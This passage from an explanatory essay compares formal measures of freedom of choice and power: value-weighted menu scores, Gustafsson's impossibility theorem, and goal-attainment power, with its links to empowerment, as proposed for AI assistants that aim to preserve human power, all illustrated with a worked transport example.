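where α is between 0 and 1. This weighted average follows from two conditions. The combined score must rise whenever one part rises and the other doesn't fall, and the value of facing one of two menus at random must be the average of their values.

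In one of Sher's examples, a worker can choose between a highly paid job with a one in ten risk of death and a safe job with low pay, and prefers the dangerous one. Removing the safe job leaves the average best value unchanged, but lowers the combined score if we value the ability to be certain of surviving. Sher concludes that an employer who imposes the risk should pay more than the extra wage that would have persuaded the worker to accept it voluntarily.

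For the transport menus, suppose α is 0.9 and being able to travel under one's own power has a value of 1. Then {train} scores 0.81 and {bus, bicycle, train} scores 0.91, so the bicycle now raises the score even though both types would take the train. But the increase comes from having a bicycle rather than from having a choice. Adding only the bus to {train} still adds nothing, and {bicycle} scores 0.55 while {bus} scores 0.45, although neither menu offers any choice.

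### Measuring the area below the options

Foster proposed a measure that uses reasonable preferences without comparing how strongly people feel. As Barberà and colleagues describe it, a menu's score is the number of conceivable options that it matches or beats under every reasonable preference. With our four vehicles, {bus} scores 2, because it matches or beats the bus and the car for both types. {bus, bicycle} scores 3 with or without the car, and either menu that includes the train scores 4.

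The result depends on which other options are on the list. {bus} and {bicycle} both score 2. Suppose we add a slower bus that nobody offers, worth 0.5 to the bus type and 0.3 to the bicycle type. Both types prefer the original bus to the slower one, so {bus} rises to 3. {bicycle} stays at 2 because the bus type prefers the slower bus to a bicycle.

Fayard and colleagues replace the list with a continuous space. They rate each option on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment or mobility, and treat the ratings as coordinates. An option is dominated if another option on the menu is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The options that remain form the menu's undominated frontier, also known as the Pareto frontier. Everything at or below some point on the frontier is the dominated region, and the score is an integral over that region:

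score(M) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da.

The function v gives the overall value of each point a. The function φ, which Fayard and colleagues call the *freedom-sensitivity function*, determines how much each point contributes to the score, based on its value. If φ is always 1, the score is the area of the region, or its volume when there are more than two dimensions.

For the transport menus, the two dimensions can be an option's worth to the bus type and its worth to the bicycle type. The bus is then the point (0.6, 0.4), and the rectangle below it has an area of 0.24. The bicycle's rectangle has the same area, and the two overlap in a square of area 0.16, so together they cover 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.32. The car is at (0, 0) and covers nothing. The train covers 0.81, including everything that the bus and the bicycle cover.

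#### From the best option to the widest range

Fayard and colleagues place their measure between two extreme views of freedom. At the *instrumental extreme*, only the best option matters. At the *intrinsic extreme*, people are free to reach a given level of well-being only if they can have every combination of ratings at that level, or something at least as good on every dimension. The score is then the lowest level at which some combination is out of reach.

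They illustrate the range with three menus, where v is the sum of an option's two ratings. The first menu has one lopsided option, (10, 3), the second has eight options spread evenly from (1, 8) to (8, 1), and the third has two options, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Menu | Intrinsic extreme | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² | Instrumental extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 3 | 74.0 | 195 | 1,540 | 13 |
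| Eight options | 8 | 84.0 | 204 | 1,302 | 9 |
| Two options | 5 | 83.5 | 210 | 1,476 | 12 |

(Fayard and colleagues print 7 where the table has 8, but 8 follows from their definition and agrees with their later calculations.)

Each menu ranks first for some choice of φ. Squaring the values favours the menu with the single best option, while taking the square root favours the menu with the widest range. This makes the formula flexible, but a planner could choose φ to get the result they wanted. Fayard and colleagues leave how to determine a person's φ to future work.

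#### When an extra option must count

The main advantage they claim over earlier measures that combine value and variety is *strong monotonicity*. If one menu covers everything another covers, its score is at least as high. If it also covers a small box outside the other menu's coverage, and that box has some width in every dimension, its score is strictly higher.

To prove this, they split the larger region into the smaller region and the remainder. The integral over the smaller region is the other menu's score. The remainder contains the box, which has positive volume, and φ is positive throughout the box except possibly where v is zero. The integral over the remainder is therefore positive, so the larger region has the higher score.

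The area may miss an option that is extremely valuable to some people and worthless to everyone else. Suppose a private taxi is worth 1 to the bus type, more than anything else in the example, and 0 to the bicycle type. The taxi's rectangle has no height, so adding it to {bus} leaves the area at 0.24, whereas the average over preferences would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

However, we can use the area without comparing how strongly the two types feel, because doubling all the bicycle type's values would double every area and leave the ranking unchanged. Near-duplicates also cause little trouble, because a bus only slightly different from the first adds little area. But a ferry with exactly the same ratings as the bus adds nothing, however different the journey. Fayard and colleagues can reply that the dimensions should already include everything that matters to the person's welfare.

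The score is easy to calculate with two dimensions. With more, the paper's exact method has to go through every combination of undominated options, and a menu with 20 such options has over a million combinations.

The area ranks the five transport menus in the same order as the average best value. {train} beats {bus, bicycle} by 0.81 to 0.32, and adding the bus and bicycle to {train} changes nothing. Even at the intrinsic extreme, which should favour variety most, {train} leads by 0.45 to 0.3 if v is the average of the two ratings. This happens because the formula counts everything worse than a menu's options towards the menu's score. The train covers the point where the bus lies, but a traveller who has only the train cannot take a bus. Fayard and colleagues accept this because they think adding a dominated option doesn't enlarge what a person can truly achieve.

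### When other people are choosing too

All these formulas start from a fixed menu, but what one person can do often depends on what others are doing. Sher gives the example of a shared bicycle. If I own a bicycle, I can go wherever it will take me, but if a community owns it, somebody else may have taken it. If this happens a third of the time, my menu has a lottery for each destination, with a two-thirds chance of getting there and a one-third chance of staying at home, as well as the option of staying at home for certain.

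Sher defines my *effective menu* as the set of lotteries I could bring about by changing my own actions while everybody else's behaviour stays the same. We score it by finding the best expected value available to each preference type and averaging over the types. We can also add a value for attributes, such as being able to reach a hospital with a probability of at least 0.9.

Suppose the traveller has a bus and a share in a bicycle, and takes the bus if the bicycle is gone. The bus type still gets 0.6. The bicycle type gets 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.53, so the average is 0.57. That is less than the 0.6 for owning a bicycle but more than the 0.5 for having only the bus.

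In Sher's example, other people want to ride the bicycle only a sixth of the time, but it is missing a third of the time because people who think they might need it keep it in their rooms. If they stopped doing so, the traveller's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.58, although the rules, the bicycle and everyone's tastes would be the same. To measure someone's freedom, we therefore have to know the written rules and also predict how people will behave under them.

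That prediction is circular, because I decide whether to hoard the bicycle partly by guessing whether you will. Sher handles this with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everybody else's. Outside equilibrium, at least one person gets less than their effective menu allows. For example, a traveller who wrongly believes that the bicycle is always gone will never look for it.

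To compare whole societies, Sher adds up what people get and subtracts a cost for the control they lack:

social score = Σ wᵢ × (best expected value for person i) − κ × Σ uᵢ × cᵢ.

The best expected value is again an average over the preferences person i might turn out to have. The cost cᵢ is the attribute value person i would have with complete control over the outcome, minus the attribute value of their effective menu. The weights wᵢ and uᵢ determine how much each person counts, and κ determines how much control matters compared with getting what one wants. If one person had complete control, others would have none, so the formula trades one person's freedom off against another's. A change that everybody wants can also lower the social score. For example, if a city could make every journey slightly faster by abolishing a right that nobody uses, doing so would lower the score if κ were large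 enough.

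## Can any measure ignore bad options and still reward choice?

Every value-weighted formula gives an odd result on at least one of the transport menus. Averaging the best option over preferences ranks a compulsory train above a free choice of bus or bicycle, and counting reasonable favourites treats adding a train to the menu as a loss. Gustafsson proved that five conditions that each look reasonable cannot all be true together, which helps to explain why such faults are so hard to avoid.

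The theorem is about the *intrinsic* value of freedom of choice, the value of having a choice for its own sake. Suppose a traveller would take the bus even if a bicycle were available. If having the bicycle as an option still makes the traveller better off, freedom of choice has intrinsic value. Its instrumental value is much less controversial, since people with more options tend to get better results.

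### Five conditions and a contradiction

In the following conditions, "better" always means that a menu offers intrinsically better freedom of choice:

1. *Diversity*: if it is reasonable to prefer either of two options to the other, a menu with both is better than a menu with only one of them.
2. *Dominance*: adding options does not make a menu better if every reasonable preference ranks something already on the menu above all of them.
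3. *Expansion*: adding options never makes a menu worse, as long as the old options remain.
4. *Parity*: no menu with one option is better than any other menu with one option.
5. *Transitivity*: if one menu is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

Gustafsson also assumes there are cases of "dominated diversity", in which reasonable people disagree about which of two options is better but would all prefer a third. Sugden's *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998) gives the example of a dental operation with three versions. One is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither drawback. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether pain is worse than side effects, but they should all prefer the third version.

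The transport example has the same structure if we treat the tastes of the two types of traveller as the only reasonable preferences. The types disagree about the bus and the bicycle, and both prefer the train. Gustafsson's proof, which uses insurance policies, then runs as follows:

1. {bus, bicycle, train} is at least as good as {train}, by Expansion.
2. {bus, bicycle, train} is not better than {train}, by Dominance.
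3. Therefore {train} and {bus, bicycle, train} are equally good.
4. {bus, bicycle, train} is at least as good as {bus, bicycle}, by Expansion.
5. {bus, bicycle} is better than {bus}, by Diversity.
6. Therefore {train} is better than {bus}, by Transitivity. It is as good as the menu of three, which is at least as good as {bus, bicycle}, which is better than {bus}.
7. But {train} is not better than {bus}, by Parity.

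Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the conditions must be false if cases of dominated diversity exist.

### Which condition does each measure break?

We can test the measures on every menu that contains some of the four vehicles, again treating the two types' tastes as the only reasonable preferences.

| Measure | Diversity | Dominance | Expansion | Parity | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
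| Plain count | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetric POWER | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Sum of values | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Best option only | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Reasonable favourites | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Average best | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Area | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |

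The plain count fails Dominance because adding the bus and the bicycle to {train} raises the score from 1 to 3. When an agent makes a single choice whose result is certain, empowerment and symmetric POWER rank menus in the same order as the count, so they also fail Dominance.

Scoring a menu by its best option alone fails Diversity, which requires {bus, bicycle} to score higher than both {bus} and {bicycle}. Under this measure, the pair only scores the same as the better of its two options. The measure also fails Parity, because {train} scores 0.9 and {bus} scores 0.5.

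The area does as well as the average best value on these four vehicles, but not in general. The private taxi, worth 1 to the bus type and 0 to the bicycle type, adds no area to {bus}. The two types disagree about whether the taxi is better than the bus, so the area violates Diversity.

A compromise between two measures can break more conditions than either of them. If the distribution behind POWER is 90% the bus type's tastes and 10% symmetric, {train} scores 0.860 and {bus} scores 0.590, so Parity fails. Adding the bus and the bicycle to {train} raises the score to 0.885, so Dominance fails too. The Dominance failure is a tenth as large as with symmetric POWER, since the score rises by 0.025 instead of 0.25. Under the theorem, a failure of any size counts, but a planner may reasonably tolerate a small one.

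Subtracting the best-option score from the average best value removes what a traveller would get without any choice, leaving only the value of flexibility. {bus} and {train} then both score 0, as Parity requires. But {bus, bicycle} scores 0.1 and {bus, bicycle, train} scores 0, so adding the train lowers the score and Expansion fails. By the theorem, any repair of this kind will violate at least one of the conditions.

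### Giving up Dominance

Cote keeps the intrinsic value of freedom and rejects Dominance. Cote disputes both steps of Gustafsson's argument about the second train, which starts out as good as the first and then becomes slow and dirty. Cote argues that even when the trains are equivalent, the traveller is responsible for a tiny difference in how the day goes, and that responsibility has a little value. Once the second train gets worse, much more depends on the choice, so the traveller is responsible for more. Cote adds that people often choose irrationally and can take pride in avoiding it. This is close to Hurka's defence of dominated options, and it has the same difficulty with the employee who is free to take a pay cut.

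Cote proposes to measure the intrinsic value of freedom with the formula

score(M) = (D(M) − 1) × Σ v(x),

where D(M) is the diversity of the menu and v(x) is the quality of each option. A menu with one option has a diversity of 1 and therefore always scores 0. For Cote, an option's quality depends on how often having it would make a person responsible for what they do instead. As a rough illustration, we can use the average worth to the two types and treat the vehicles as completely different from one another, so that diversity equals the number of options.

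| Menu | Diversity − 1 | Sum of qualities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {bus, bicycle} | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| {train} | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The formula fails only Dominance. Adding the car to {bus, bicycle} doubles the score even though the car's own quality is zero, because the car makes the menu more diverse and the formula multiplies diversity by quality. Weighting options by value therefore doesn't guarantee that a worthless option adds nothing.

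Cote also discusses a simpler approach that excludes the car by using a fixed standard of approval, which an option passes or fails regardless of what else is on the menu. Suppose the bus, the bicycle and the train pass, the car fails, and a menu's score is the number of options that pass, or 1 if none do. The five menus then score 1, 2, 2, 1 and 3. The car adds nothing, but the bus and the bicycle still count when the traveller also has a train.

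On these menus, this measure ignores bad options and rewards choice. It can do both because it counts an option as bad only if it falls below a fixed standard, whereas Dominance concerns options that are worse than something else on the menu. The train dominates the bus and the bicycle, for example, but both are still good ways to travel.

A fixed standard also has problems. Sen's second car might pass it despite the defective gearbox, and would then count as much as the sound one. A patient might also have to choose between amputation and a dangerous drug, both of which fail the standard. The score would be 1 whether the patient was offered one treatment or both, so the measure would violate Diversity if reasonable patients disagreed about the treatments. Cote's version avoids this by breaking ties with the total number of options, but then {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} again ranks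 above {bus, bicycle}.

### Giving up one of the others

Someone might reject Expansion because they think only options a person could reasonably choose contribute to freedom. On this view, adding the train removes a real choice, since nobody then has a good reason to take the bus or the bicycle. Gustafsson replies with a case in which the new option is only slightly better than the old ones. Suppose the train is worth 0.61 to both types of traveller, and each type's favourite of the two old options is worth 0.6. The objection then implies that adding the train destroys a valuable choice and improves the journey by only 0.01, so the traveller should be worse off overall. That is hard to believe when the bus and the bicycle are still there.

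Another reason to reject Expansion is that too many options can make it hard to choose well. This may be a good objection when a menu has hundreds of options, but the proof needs no more than three options.

The argument for Parity is that a menu with one option offers no choice, so two such menus cannot differ in freedom of choice or, therefore, in the value of that freedom. Gustafsson once held instead that a menu offers more freedom if it serves a wider range of possible preferences. A train may serve everyone better than a bus, but Gustafsson now doubts that this always means more freedom of choice.

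Carter, Steiner and Kramer reject Parity because they also count what people are prevented from doing. On their view, an able-bodied person forced to do one thing may be less free than a disabled person forced to do the same thing, because the force rules out more actions for the able-bodied person. Cote finds this implausible for two slaves who have no choice about anything, since the abler slave may have lost more freedom but both now have equally little.

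Kramer also doubts that menus with one option exist, because anyone who can perform an action can also refrain from it. Gustafsson answers that the single option can be something that happens to a person. If an unstoppable wall is pushing someone along, their menu has one option, even if they perform no action.

Puppe and Xu accept only a restricted form of Parity. They require two menus with one option each to tie if both options would contribute to freedom when offered together. So {bus} ties with {bicycle}, but {train} can rank above {bus}. The last line of Gustafsson's proof therefore no longer follows. Their rule also measures something besides choice, since neither {train} nor {bus} offers any.

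Transitivity is the hardest condition to give up, because a ranking that lacks it may not tell a planner which menu is best. Gustafsson argues that all "at least as ... as" comparisons are transitive, such as "at least as tall as". A ranking can violate transitivity while meeting the other conditions, for example by letting all menus with one option tie and using Puppe and Xu's rule for every other comparison. {train} would then tie with {bus, bicycle, train} and with {bus}, even though {bus, bicycle, train} beats {bus}.

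*Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* proves that supplementing a freedom ranking of menus with a person's preferences gives a transitive ranking only if the preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it puts one menu above another. A planner therefore cannot rely on preferences to correct a count that ranks menus wrongly.

### Two ideas of freedom

Gustafsson's theorem is a variation on one that Jones and Sugden proved in 1982. They used the example of a prisoner whose cell is unlocked but who will be shot if he leaves it. Adding the option of staying in the cell significantly improves the menu {get shot}, but adding the option of being shot does not improve the menu {stay}. It follows that {stay} is better than {get shot}, although neither menu offers a choice.

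Gustafsson thinks that people who value freedom for its own sake can escape this earlier version. A prisoner who gains the option of staying alive has gained something, but it may be a better outcome rather than more freedom. Diversity avoids this problem because it applies only when either option could reasonably be preferred, and no reasonable prisoner would prefer to be shot.

Jones and Sugden concluded that people confuse two ideas of what makes choice valuable. One is *range*, a menu's ability to satisfy many different reasonable preferences. The other is *significant choosing*, which requires a person to make a decision that matters. Each condition looks right because we switch between these ideas without noticing.

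The two ideas match two rows in the table. If range is what matters, {train} is better than {bus} because it serves both types better, so Parity is false. The average best value gives this result. If significant choosing is what matters, all one-option menus tie, but adding a train to {bus, bicycle} makes a difficult decision trivial, so Expansion is false. The value of flexibility and the count of reasonable favourites both give this result.

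Sugden accepts that most people would rather not face the difficult decision but asks, in a passage that Gustafsson quotes, "why should we expect the development of valuable faculties to be pleasurable?" Gustafsson objects that this makes choice valuable as a means of developing those faculties, so it has no bearing on the intrinsic value of choice.

Gustafsson also argues that the contradiction returns for the overall value of freedom, which takes both ideas into account. For example, suppose we measure overall value by adding κ times the value of flexibility to the average best value. Then {train} still scores higher than {bus}, so Parity fails whatever κ is. If κ is greater than 3, {bus, bicycle} also scores higher than {bus, bicycle, train}, so Expansion fails as well.

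But this objection to Jones and Sugden is weaker than it seems. Anyone who thinks range is part of the value of freedom already has a reason to reject Parity, both for the combined value and for range alone. Gustafsson has to show that range is not part of the value of freedom of choice, and the theorem doesn't show that.

### Does freedom have intrinsic value?

Gustafsson himself gives up Diversity. Of the five conditions, only Diversity requires some menus to differ in value, so a measure that gave every menu the same score would satisfy the other four. That measure would be correct if freedom of choice had no intrinsic value and were valuable only for what it helps people get.

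One objection is that the same reasoning would show that democracy has no intrinsic value, since Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. Few people draw that conclusion. Gustafsson replies that democracy may well be valuable only for its results, and that one of Arrow's conditions is doubtful. Another objection is that if freedom has no intrinsic value, nobody can have reliable intuitions about what that value would be like. Gustafsson replies that an atheist who argues from the existence of evil can likewise reason about what a good and all-powerful God would do without believing in one.

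These replies defend the form of the argument, but its conclusion still depends on the other four conditions being more plausible than Diversity. Cote's case against Dominance and Jones and Sugden's case against Parity both leave room to doubt that they are. The theorem proves that at least one of the five conditions must be rejected, but it is much weaker evidence that Diversity is the one to reject.

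### Choosing a condition to break

A measure of power must satisfy all five conditions only if it is meant to track the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. The prison governor needs a measure of the amount of freedom, and such a measure can violate Dominance. A measure of how well a menu serves people's needs can violate Parity, because a compulsory train is more useful than a compulsory bus. An obviously best answer may spoil an exercise for a teacher who wants pupils to practise making decisions, and a measure that violates Expansion would reflect this.

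The theorem also leaves out the choices that an option would open up later. {train} and {bus} offer equally little choice at the station, but if the train goes to a city with a hundred things to do and the bus goes to an empty field, the train's passengers will have more power when they arrive. Empowerment and POWER can include these later choices when computed over several steps, and may then rank {train} above {bus} without weighting either by value.

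A planner who cares about both amount and usefulness could use a ranking described by Foster, which puts one menu at least as high as another only if it has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. This ranks {train} above {bus}, which breaks Parity, and {bus, bicycle, train} above {train}, which breaks Dominance. It also cannot compare {train} with {bus, bicycle}, because {train} has the better option but {bus, bicycle} has more options. The planner could instead report the count and the average best value separately. Abolishing the bus and the bicycle would then leave the average at 0.9 but cut the count from 3 to 1.

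## Can we count attainable goals instead of states?

Empowerment gives a state the same credit whether or not anyone could want to reach it. Goal-attainment power instead starts from a list of goals a person might have, and the score depends on how reliably the person could attain each one. Heitzig and Potham, who took the basic idea from Sen, chose the formula in 2025 partly for the incentives it would give an AI system. In August 2026, they derived most of the formula from axioms.

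A goal here is a condition that either holds or doesn't, such as "be on the bus". Formally, a goal is the set of states in which its condition holds, so the traveller achieves this one by taking any of the fifty free seats. The list of goals under consideration is called the *goal family*.

### How attainable is one goal?

The capability C(s, g) measures how well a person in state s could attain goal g if they were pursuing it. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise,

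C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and γ is a discount factor a little below one.

Capability is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay by the discount factor γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is to reach a hospital. From the station, a train gets there in one step 80% of the time and otherwise strands the traveller for good. The capability at the station is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0), or 0.72. If the traveller can always get from home to the station in one step, the capability at home is 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65.

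To calculate that probability, we need a model of how the person would pursue the goal, including any mistakes, habits and false beliefs. Standard POWER counts winning the lottery as something a ticket buyer can do, but a buyer's capability for winning is only the probability of guessing the number. Capability also depends on other people's behaviour. If other people are using a shared bicycle a third of the time, a traveller's capability for cycling is 2/3, ignoring delay.

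Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability, but these don't fully determine the formula, since they also allow versions that stretch or compress the probabilities. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest version for practical reasons. Each person's score always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody's score can dominate because they feel more strongly than others.

### Combining the goals

A person's power is then

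power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goal family and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain, the sum is k and their power is log₂ k. Two such goals give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. If the person succeeded only nine times in ten at each of the eight, then with an exponent of 2 the sum would be 8 × 0.81, or 6.48, and their power would be 2.70 bits. (These figures, and those for the transport menus below, leave out discounting and any goals that already hold.)

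The formula follows from seven axioms:

1. *Neutrality*: power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
2. *Monotonicity*: making any goal more attainable increases power, and small changes in attainability have small effects.
3. *Independence*: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them offers more power.
4. *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
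5. *Reliability preference*: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
6. *Delay invariance*: discounting every goal by the same factor does not change how situations rank.
7. *Additivity*: power over two independent matters is the sum of the power over each.

The first four axioms mean we can apply some function to every capability, add up the results and rank situations by the total. Reliability preference makes the function curve upwards, and delay invariance leaves only powers such as C² or C³. Additivity then requires taking the logarithm of the total. For example, someone who independently chooses one of two journeys and one of three lunches has six combined goals, and log₂ 6 equals log₂ 2 plus log₂ 3.

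Neutrality makes every goal go through the same function. Without it, a designer could count curing an illness ten times as much as finding a parking space. Neutrality resembles Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all menus with one option offer the same freedom, and it similarly prevents the formula from distinguishing good goals from bad ones once we have listed them.

The case for reliability preference is that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose one coin decides between goals A and B, and another decides between C and D. A person who picks which coin to toss has a capability of 1/2 for each of the four goals. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits, whereas two certain outcomes give 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the choice of coin determines which pair the outcome comes from.

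However, reliability preference also makes an improvement to an easy goal count for more than an equal improvement to a hard one. With an exponent of 2, raising the chance of getting a coffee from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, while raising the chance of recovering from an illness from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Most patients would prefer the better chance of recovery, but neutrality prevents the formula from giving recovery more weight.

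Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. If there are k possible outcomes and each is a goal, a person scores log₂ k bits if they fully control the outcome, 0 if it is fixed whatever they do, and −log₂ k if it is random whatever they do. A lamp that obeys its buttons therefore gives 1 bit, a lamp that stays dark gives 0, and a lamp that flickers at random gives −1. Empowerment gives 0 for both broken lamps, which seems right for a measure of power because neither lets the person affect anything, even though the random lamp is less predictable.

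### How attaining goals relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much information the course of events gives about a person's goal. If a person is equally likely to want any of four things and always gets what they want, an observer can tell which one they wanted, so goal revelation is 2 bits. If the person acts the same way whatever they want, goal revelation is zero.

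They prove that four quantities always come in this order, from smallest to largest:

1. a minimum amount of goal revelation, calculated from goal-attainment power;
2. actual goal revelation;
3. the information that the person's actions carry into the course of events;
4. empowerment.

The minimum exists because an observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal came true. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so events must carry at least as much information about the goal as such accurate guessing requires. This argument assumes that the goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely. What events reveal about the goal cannot exceed the information in the person's actions, because the goal affects the world only through those actions. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could carry, so the person's own way of acting cannot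 carry more.

A high score for goal attainment therefore guarantees a certain amount of revelation and empowerment. The reverse is false, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each of these two larger quantities, which people might use instead of goal attainment.

#### The switchboard

In their first counterexample, a person has three moves and wants to enter one of four rooms. There is also a board of seven switches, unrelated to any of the goals. An assistant decides whether the doors work or the switches do.

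If the switches work, the person can flip any one of them or do nothing at each move. That makes eight possibilities per move and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot enter any room. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three moves, or never enter one. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits, and the person can attain any of the four goals with certainty. An assistant maximising the person's empowerment would turn on the switches and lock the doors.

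Goal-attainment power reverses the ranking, with 2 bits when the doors work and minus infinity when they don't. The score can fall below zero because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop a requirement of Heitzig and Potham's that prevents it. Scoring only the final state, as Klyubin and colleagues did, would not fix empowerment's ranking. After three moves, the person could leave the board in any of 64 configurations (6 bits), but could end up in only five places if the doors worked (2.32 bits). The gap also grows with the size of the board. With a hundred switches and ten moves, the switches would give 66.6 bits and the doors 5.4.

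This proves that empowerment can favour a useless interface, but not that it often does. A defender of empowerment could also leave the switches out of the description of the state, but they would have to decide that nobody cares about them, which is a judgement about goals.

#### The scrambled buttons

The second counterexample concerns an assistant that maximises goal revelation. A person wants one of two things and presses the matching button. The interface works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns the goal whenever the interface works.

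Now suppose somebody swaps the wiring, so that each button delivers what the other one should. The person never gets what they want, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well from the wrong result. With an exponent of 2, goal-attainment power falls from 0.70 bits to minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a similar observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that randomly reassigning an interface's keys does not change how much information the user's commands carry into the next state.

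The example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other button, and both goals would again succeed 90% of the time. The swap therefore removes the person's power only until they notice it. Capability can reflect this because it uses the person's likely behaviour. Empowerment is calculated from the true probabilities, so it is the same before and after the swap, whether or not the person has noticed.

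#### Fifty thousand random situations

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme. To see how much the measures differ in more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 situations each. In every situation, a person could take one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the simulated person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

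Average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and goal attainment guaranteed at least 0.274 bits. Full revelation of five equally likely goals would be 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall came from the random outcomes, and a small part came from cases where the same action was best for two goals.

The situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The situation with the most goal revelation had the highest guaranteed minimum in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but with 50 situations to choose from, unrelated measures would agree only about 2% of the time.

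The whole rankings of situations by empowerment and by the guaranteed minimum also agreed fairly well. Ranking by the guaranteed minimum is the same here as ranking by goal-attainment power with the exponent set to 1. The average Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, so they put about 79% of pairs of situations in the same order. They agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes.

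These conditions favour agreement between empowerment and goal attainment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped any buttons. The two measures would probably agree less often in real computer systems, which have many details that hardly anyone cares about.

### Does a harmful goal count?

The useless switches don't add to goal-attainment power, but the car without brakes still can. If the family of goals includes "be in a crashed car", neutrality means that it counts as much as "be on the train". We can leave it out, but then we are making a value judgment through our choice of goals instead of through weights.

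The transport menus show how much depends on this choice. Suppose the first family has one goal for each of the four vehicles, with the car's goal being a crash. The second family leaves out the crash. The third consists of four purposes: arriving safely (by bus, bicycle or train), arriving safely and fast (by train), getting exercise (by bicycle) and being able to read on the way (by bus or train). The menus then have the following goal-attainment power, in bits:

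| Menu | Four vehicles | Without the crash | Four purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bus} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {bus, bicycle} | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| {bus, bicycle, car without brakes} | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| {train} | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| {bus, bicycle, train} | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 |

Every column satisfies neutrality. The first gives the same scores as empowerment. The second is the logarithm of the number of options that pass a fixed standard of approval. It also fails Gustafsson's Dominance condition, because adding the bus and the bicycle to {train} raises the score from 0 to 1.58. In the third column, the train is worth more than the bus because it serves more of the listed purposes. This is very close to the measure Sher describes, which gives each attribute a value and adds the values up, except that here every attribute must have the same value. A designer who thought speed was especially important could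 get around that restriction by listing several goals that only a fast train can attain.

Heitzig and Potham place one condition on the family, *coverage*, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The current state then always satisfies some goal, so nobody's power can be negative. The second family could meet this condition without a separate goal for the crash by adding the goal "anything at all happens", which covers every state. That goal is always attained, so the car would still get no credit for being able to crash.

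As an example of a harmful option, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper describes giving somebody a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Being in a coma counts as another goal the person could attain, so having the pill increases their power for the moment. The increase is small for a person with many other goals. Going from 100 goals they are certain to attain to 101 adds only 0.014 bits. An AI system maximising long-term human power would usually withhold the pill, because a person in a coma can attain almost nothing.

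This deals with harms that take away power later, but not with harms that leave it intact. A painful operation and a painless one may leave a patient equally able to pursue every goal in the family. If the painful version counts as a separate goal, offering it increases the patient's power, and nothing later cancels the increase.

A harmful option can lower the score immediately if it interferes with other goals. Without whisky in the house, the former drinker can reliably choose between reading and walking, which gives 1 bit of power. With it, they often end up drinking instead, so their capability is 0.4 for reading, 0.4 for walking and 1 for drinking. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 0.16 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.32, so their power falls to 0.40 bits. But a television that distracted them just as often would lower the score by the same amount, so the formula measures interference, not harm.

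### Goals that would come true anyway

In the third column of the table, a traveller who must take the bus has 1 bit of power because two of the listed purposes are certain to be fulfilled, even though the traveller cannot affect anything. A traveller who must take the train scores even higher. If goals can overlap, the measure counts conditions that would hold whatever the person did. A prisoner who is always warm, fed and dry could score higher than a free person who can choose between two uncertain jobs.

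Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a way to correct for this when measuring goal revelation. They compare how often people fulfil the goal they are pursuing with how often a goal would be fulfilled by chance. If P is the first rate and Q is the second, goal revelation is at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

For the compulsory bus, two of the four purposes are fulfilled regardless, so P and Q are both 1/2 and the formula gives 0 bits. The compulsory train also gives 0 bits, because P and Q are both 3/4.

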